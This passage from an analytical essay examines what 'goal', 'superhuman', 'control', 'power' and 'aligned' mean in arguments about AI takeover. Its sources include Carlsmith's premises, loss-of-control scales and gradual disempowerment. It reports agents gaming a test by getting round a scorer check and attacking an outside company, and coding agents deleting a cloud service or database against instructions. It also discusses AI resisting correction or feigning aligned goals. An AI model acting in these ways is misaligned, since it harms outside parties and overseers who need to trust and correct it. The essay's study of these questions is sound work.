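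The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, sees a second motive, gaining general knowledge and capability, as instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. The basic argument would lead us to expect this. But general knowledge would also help an agent that only wanted to pass this one test.

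The behavioural definition from October 2022 fits this case badly because it is about achieving an objective, and these agents did their damage while trying to achieve one. They spent much of their effort getting round a check that OpenAI apparently hadn't included in the scorer. The score that Everitt and colleagues use measures how strongly agents pursue a goal, but somebody first has to decide what these agents' goal was. If it was to solve an impossible task honestly, full ability does no better than acting at random, so the score's denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The score might be high if the goal was to pass by any means.

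The finding can be stated without the word "goal". Hundreds of agents looked for illegitimate ways to pass a test and attacked an outside company in the process. This is evidence against the future Grace sketched, in which AI systems "rarely do anything shocking", but much weaker evidence that such agents would try to take over the world. Grace argues that taking over the world would require far too much effort to be worthwhile for most goals, and passing a test is surely one of those goals.

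The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent", so other models might behave differently. The investigation didn't cover how the agents came to have these motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for inquiries into that question, and it puts "motives" in quotation marks.

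### How superhuman?

"Superhuman" has a similar problem in part III. Grace uses it for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, but the argument in part III only works for systems that could take control of the future from everyone. She thinks these levels of capability are far apart, because people are powerful mainly through sharing and storing what they learn. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace says that all AI systems together could probably take over the world if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations, but probably not if they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann.

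The range between those two is enormous, and ability doesn't lie on a single scale. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI can master 200 languages and beat everyone at Go while lacking other abilities. They conclude that there may be no definite "AGI moment", when AI reaches human level in general, only a steady increase in risk as abilities like persuasion and hacking improve. By late 2026 AI was beating experts in some fields and still failing simple questions about pictures. It is already superhuman if that means better than any person at something, but not if it means better at everything. Part III depends on a different threshold from either of these. A system that could outmanoeuvre governments could still be dangerous even if it sometimes miscounted the objects in a photograph.

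Official language has made the confusion worse. In September 2026, the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directed US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. However, the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" in December. Superintelligence in the usual sense is still hypothetical, but the new official sense presumably covers existing software such as spam filters. Someone who hears that the government already uses super intelligence, and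 remembers that superintelligence could overpower humanity, can easily confuse the two senses.

The October 2022 reply has a better threshold. It rejects "somewhat more capable" as too unclear for judging how big the risk is, and argues instead that people will keep building more capable AI until some of it could disempower humanity. This avoids the comparison with one clever person, but it also makes part III true almost by definition. The dispute then moves to whether people will build such AI and what goals it will have.

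One commenter objected that this threshold changes over time. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably do the same. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. An AI that could have overpowered the world of 2022 might likewise fail against a later world with better defences and other AI systems guarding it. One of the reply's authors admitted that they hadn't dealt with this well, but expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it. If that's right, the relevant comparison is between AI systems with bad goals and everything that could restrain them at the time, including other AI. We can learn little about that from tests that compare one model with one human expert.

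## What "control", "power" and "aligned" have to mean

A small example shows when Grace is right that control isn't zero-sum.

Suppose a town and an AI system both care whether a lake gets drained, and we measure each one's control by the chance that it gets the outcome it chooses. If both want the lake drained, their chances are the same, and a better pump might raise both from 40% to 90%. If the town wants the lake drained and the AI wants it kept, their chances add up to 100%, so one can gain control only if the other loses it.

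Most goals are neither identical nor opposite. In Grace's example, one party loves red things and another loves cubes. If energy were plentiful, each could have a 100% chance of success. If there were only enough energy to achieve one of the two goals, their chances couldn't add up to more than 100%.

The basic argument can't go straight from AI systems gaining control to people losing it. It first has to show that their goals conflict, which is the purpose of part II. If most goals give their holder a reason to control everything, the holders of nearly any two goals will compete for resources. Zero-sum control then follows from part II and isn't a separate assumption. But if part II is weak, part III can't make up for it, because very powerful systems whose goals do us little harm could leave people with more of what they want.

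This way of measuring control has an obvious flaw. Anyone who wants the sun to rise gets a perfect score. The town also scores 90% when the AI agrees with it, even if the AI would have ignored it. A second measure asks how much difference the town's choice makes, holding the AI's choice fixed:

control = P(drained, if the town chooses draining) − P(drained, if the town chooses keeping)

Suppose the town's choice determines the outcome 30% of the time, the AI's choice 20% of the time, and the weather the other 50%. The town's control is then 0.3 and the AI's is 0.2, regardless of what either wants. Better engineering could cut the weather's share to 10% and give each party 45%, so both would gain control. Once the weather's share is zero, though, one party can gain control only if the other loses some, even if they agree about everything.

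So control needn't be zero-sum on either measure, though for different reasons. Elsewhere in her post, however, Grace asks whether a clever person called Charlotte would end up with a greater "share of control" than David. Shares are zero-sum by definition, but David could get more of what he wants even as his share shrinks. Someone who argues that AI will make most of the decisions therefore hasn't yet shown that people will dislike the results.

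### Control of what?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that people who write at length about losing control to AI rarely define control. Most of these writers mean losing control of the AI itself. They often imply, without explaining how, that we would then lose control of the things we care about, such as the food supply.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This rules out the sunrise, which is a foregone conclusion, and winning the lottery, which is possible but which nobody can do reliably.

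They think control has four requirements. You must be able to set and change goals. You need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, as when a thermostat reads the temperature and turns on the heating. You need enough capacity to deal with whatever happens, which a small heater lacks in a blizzard. And the goals of anyone you rely on must fit well enough with yours. If a driver steals the parcels, the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries, although the driver still controls the truck.

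People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts can receive so much AI-generated fake evidence, and journals so many fake papers, that they can't do their work. In the lake example, this would mean that luck determines more of the outcome and everyone determines less.

People can lose control to systems far below superintelligence. Chin and colleagues cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt part of the company's cloud service, causing an outage of over 13 hours.

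On its own, this definition is too broad to support a conclusion about existential risk. Chin and colleagues say it covers people who miss trains and governments that lose elections. Somebody could truthfully say that AI is already causing loss of control, add that loss of control could end humanity, and leave listeners thinking that humanity's end has begun. To avoid this, a speaker has to say who has lost control, of which goals, and whether they can get it back.

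In their example of the *Titanic*, each failure was a loss of control, but only some combinations of failures were fatal. The ship could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York.

The definition is hardest to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no government and no agreed list of goals. Chin and colleagues give one good example of humanity in control. People noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried out the ban. Wars are an obvious example of the opposite. If our control has always been this patchy, the worry must be that AI will make it much worse, and anyone who argues this has to say how much worse would be a catastrophe.

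### Putting loss of control on a scale

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that even the official definitions differ. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers cases where people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires "no clear path to regaining control". When a coding system wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, that was arguably loss of control by the first definition but not the second.

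Stix and colleagues propose grading loss of control by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They describe three degrees. "Deviation" is harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

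To see where the literature falls on this scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the economic damage. They converted each estimate into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62, and is adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, which scores 71, so none of them counts as a deviation, and four end in human extinction.

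Stix and colleagues admit that cost is an imperfect measure. They also use the same figure for severity and persistence, so their chart can't distinguish a severe disaster that is quick to stop from a smaller one that never ends. The grades still help distinguish a wiped database from extinction.

A more serious problem for the basic argument is that they leave out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature". Part III predicts disempowerment if AI gathers power gradually. People might live in a booming economy and permanently have no say in it, and a scale based on economic damage would hardly register this.

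Kulveit and colleagues described a process of this kind in 2025 and called it "gradual disempowerment". As Chin and colleagues summarise it, the economy, culture and governments could each drift away from what people prefer, until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This could happen without an AI ever seizing anything. The definition that is easiest to measure therefore leaves out one of the main scenarios, and the definition that includes it also covers everyday events such as missing a train.

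### Giving control away

People might also hand decisions to AI willingly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) repeats a distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing it. People constantly delegate without losing control, as a delivery company does when it leaves the steering to its drivers, so willingly delegating to AI need not be passive loss of control.

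The two measures from the lake example give different results when the town delegates a decision. If the town lets a trusted AI decide, and the AI decides as the town would have, the town still gets what it wants but its own choice no longer affects the outcome. Neither measure shows whether the town can take the decision back, but Chin and colleagues' first requirement covers this because it includes being able to change your goals.

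The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system. Klarna said the system did the work of 700 people and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring people. Klarna lost some control of its service but kept control of the decision to use AI. A country that delegated its budget, courts and army to AI might find after twenty years that nobody remembered how to run them, or that the AI wouldn't give back control.

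Willing delegation seems best described as a loss of control once people can no longer reverse it, however happy they were to begin it. Whether that loss is also a catastrophe is a separate question. Chin and colleagues mention "AI successionists", who are open to AI systems eventually replacing humanity. If the successionists got their way, humanity would have lost control permanently, and they might call that a success. The basic argument therefore needs part II again to show that what comes afterwards is bad.

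Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deals with this by limiting his subject to disempowerment that people didn't intend. He allows that sharing power with AI systems may ultimately be right, but wants us to do so deliberately and knowingly. This is sensible, though the line between intended and unintended disempowerment isn't sharp. Companies may delegate decisions to AI systems because their competitors do, and voters may agree to give up power after years of persuasion by the systems that would benefit.

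### Power

Carlsmith's report is also the most careful attempt to make "power" do its work in the argument. By power he means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing resources or influence over people. He then argues for six premises about what will happen by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
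2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in these ways and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

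He gave the first three premises probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so he thought there was roughly a one in four chance that the last three would hold if the first three did. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

This version removes several of Grace's worries. It doesn't treat AI systems as utility maximisers. It doesn't assume that humans lose whatever AI gains, because the premises are only about systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. It also doesn't require anyone to define human values. Carlsmith calls behaviour "misaligned" if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI running an electricity grid might wrongly favour one town over another during storms, which would be misaligned and harmful. But it wouldn't threaten the whole future unless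 it also tried to gain or keep power, for example by resisting correction.

If power is whatever helps with most objectives, then almost by definition most agents have some use for it, as Carlsmith says himself. But it doesn't follow that power is worth the trouble of getting. In his example, most people wouldn't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. We would still need to know whether a takeover would be more like starting the company or picking up the cheque for an AI.

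Carlsmith's evidence includes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek. The hiders had no use for ramps themselves, but learned to lock them away because the seekers could use them to get over walls. This shows that systems can learn to control resources without any direct reward for doing so. But the game was zero-sum, so the experiment can't show that systems would fight us for resources if their goals were compatible with ours.

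Carlsmith also assigns probabilities to premises that contain other vague terms. He knows of no good threshold of AI ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, so his first premise uses an imprecise one. It is also unclear whether power-seeking is "intended" when designers think a system will probably seek power, don't want it to, and release it anyway. He credits Grace with pressing this case, counts it as unintended, and admits that his choice "isn't particularly principled".

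He doesn't think his premises are precise enough for a real forecast, and he lists unclear abstractions about agency among the most likely ways for such arguments to mislead. A figure like his 40% for premise 3 therefore reflects uncertainty both about what will happen and about what would count as "much harder", so two people could give the same figure and mean different things by it.

This is still an improvement, because a reader can reject the 40% and see how the total changes, which they can't do with a sentence about AI "taking control". Most of the vagueness also concerns borderline cases. If AI systems had taken over every government and army against everyone's wishes, people wouldn't need a better definition of power to recognize that the systems had it.

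### Aligned with what?

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by the AI researcher David Krueger, explains some of the disagreement over "aligned". The word originally referred to the hard problem of making an AI whose aims fit yours so well that you could safely delegate to it. Later, GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, could continue a list of fruits with their French names, adding "Pomme" after "Apple", but it didn't follow ordinary instructions. Researchers used alignment techniques to fix this, and many began to use "alignment" to mean simply getting language models to do what we want.

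Suppose a woman tells her AI assistant at midnight to send her boss a furious letter of resignation. An assistant that is aligned in the sense of following instructions sends it, while one that is aligned in the sense of sharing her values might suggest waiting until morning. Whether she can safely leave either of them in charge of her email depends on what it would do in situations she hasn't thought of, and she needs some way to find that out. Krueger calls finding this out the assurance problem and thinks it may be much harder than the rest.

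More precise terms haven't solved the problem. Krueger uses "intent alignment" for an AI that behaves as intended. Carlsmith cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who uses the term for an AI that is *trying* to do what a person wants. If an AI tries to make money for its owner on the stock market but loses all the owner's money, it is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense but not in Krueger's.

Carlsmith also distinguishes "fully aligned" systems, whose objectives wouldn't cause them to misbehave on any physically possible input, from "practically aligned" ones, whose objectives don't cause them to misbehave on the inputs they actually receive. Good test results are only limited evidence of either, since testers may not have tried the inputs that would cause misbehavior.

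"Learning human values" can mean coming to understand what people value or coming to value it oneself, and it is easy to switch between the two senses without noticing. A good con artist has learned their victim's values only in the first sense. Someone might argue that AI systems trained on vast amounts of human writing will learn our values, and that a system that has learned our values will treat us well. The first claim is plausible if learning values means understanding them, and the second if it means adopting them, but the argument works only if the meaning is the same in both claims.

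Grace comes close to equating an AI's understanding of her values with its having them when she writes that if AI learns her values as well as it learns faces, it will plausibly carry them out better than she does. A program that generates faces has no other job, so what it has learned about faces shows up in what it produces. But an agent could have an excellent model of her values and use it to pursue something else. Grace acknowledges that training might accidentally create a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the right goals, and her optimism depends on avoiding that. The evidence from faces therefore supports only the claim that AI will understand her values, and separate evidence is needed to show that it will have them.

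Assuming that an AI must share all our values to be safe makes the situation look worse than it is, though Krueger thinks the confusions he lists all make it look better. As Carlsmith points out, a cleaning robot doesn't need to know its owner's politics or taste in romantic partners. It could shut down or ask for help when it meets something its designers didn't plan for. Grace adds that people's values differ, so an AI could differ somewhat from any one of us without disaster. Krueger agrees that the real question is how aligned an AI needs to be, and says nobody knows the answer.

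He also asks whose intentions or values the AI would be aligned with. An AI that does what a company wants is aligned with the company, which may care more about profit than about people. If every company had such an AI, each could consider its own aligned, and together they could still bring about the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
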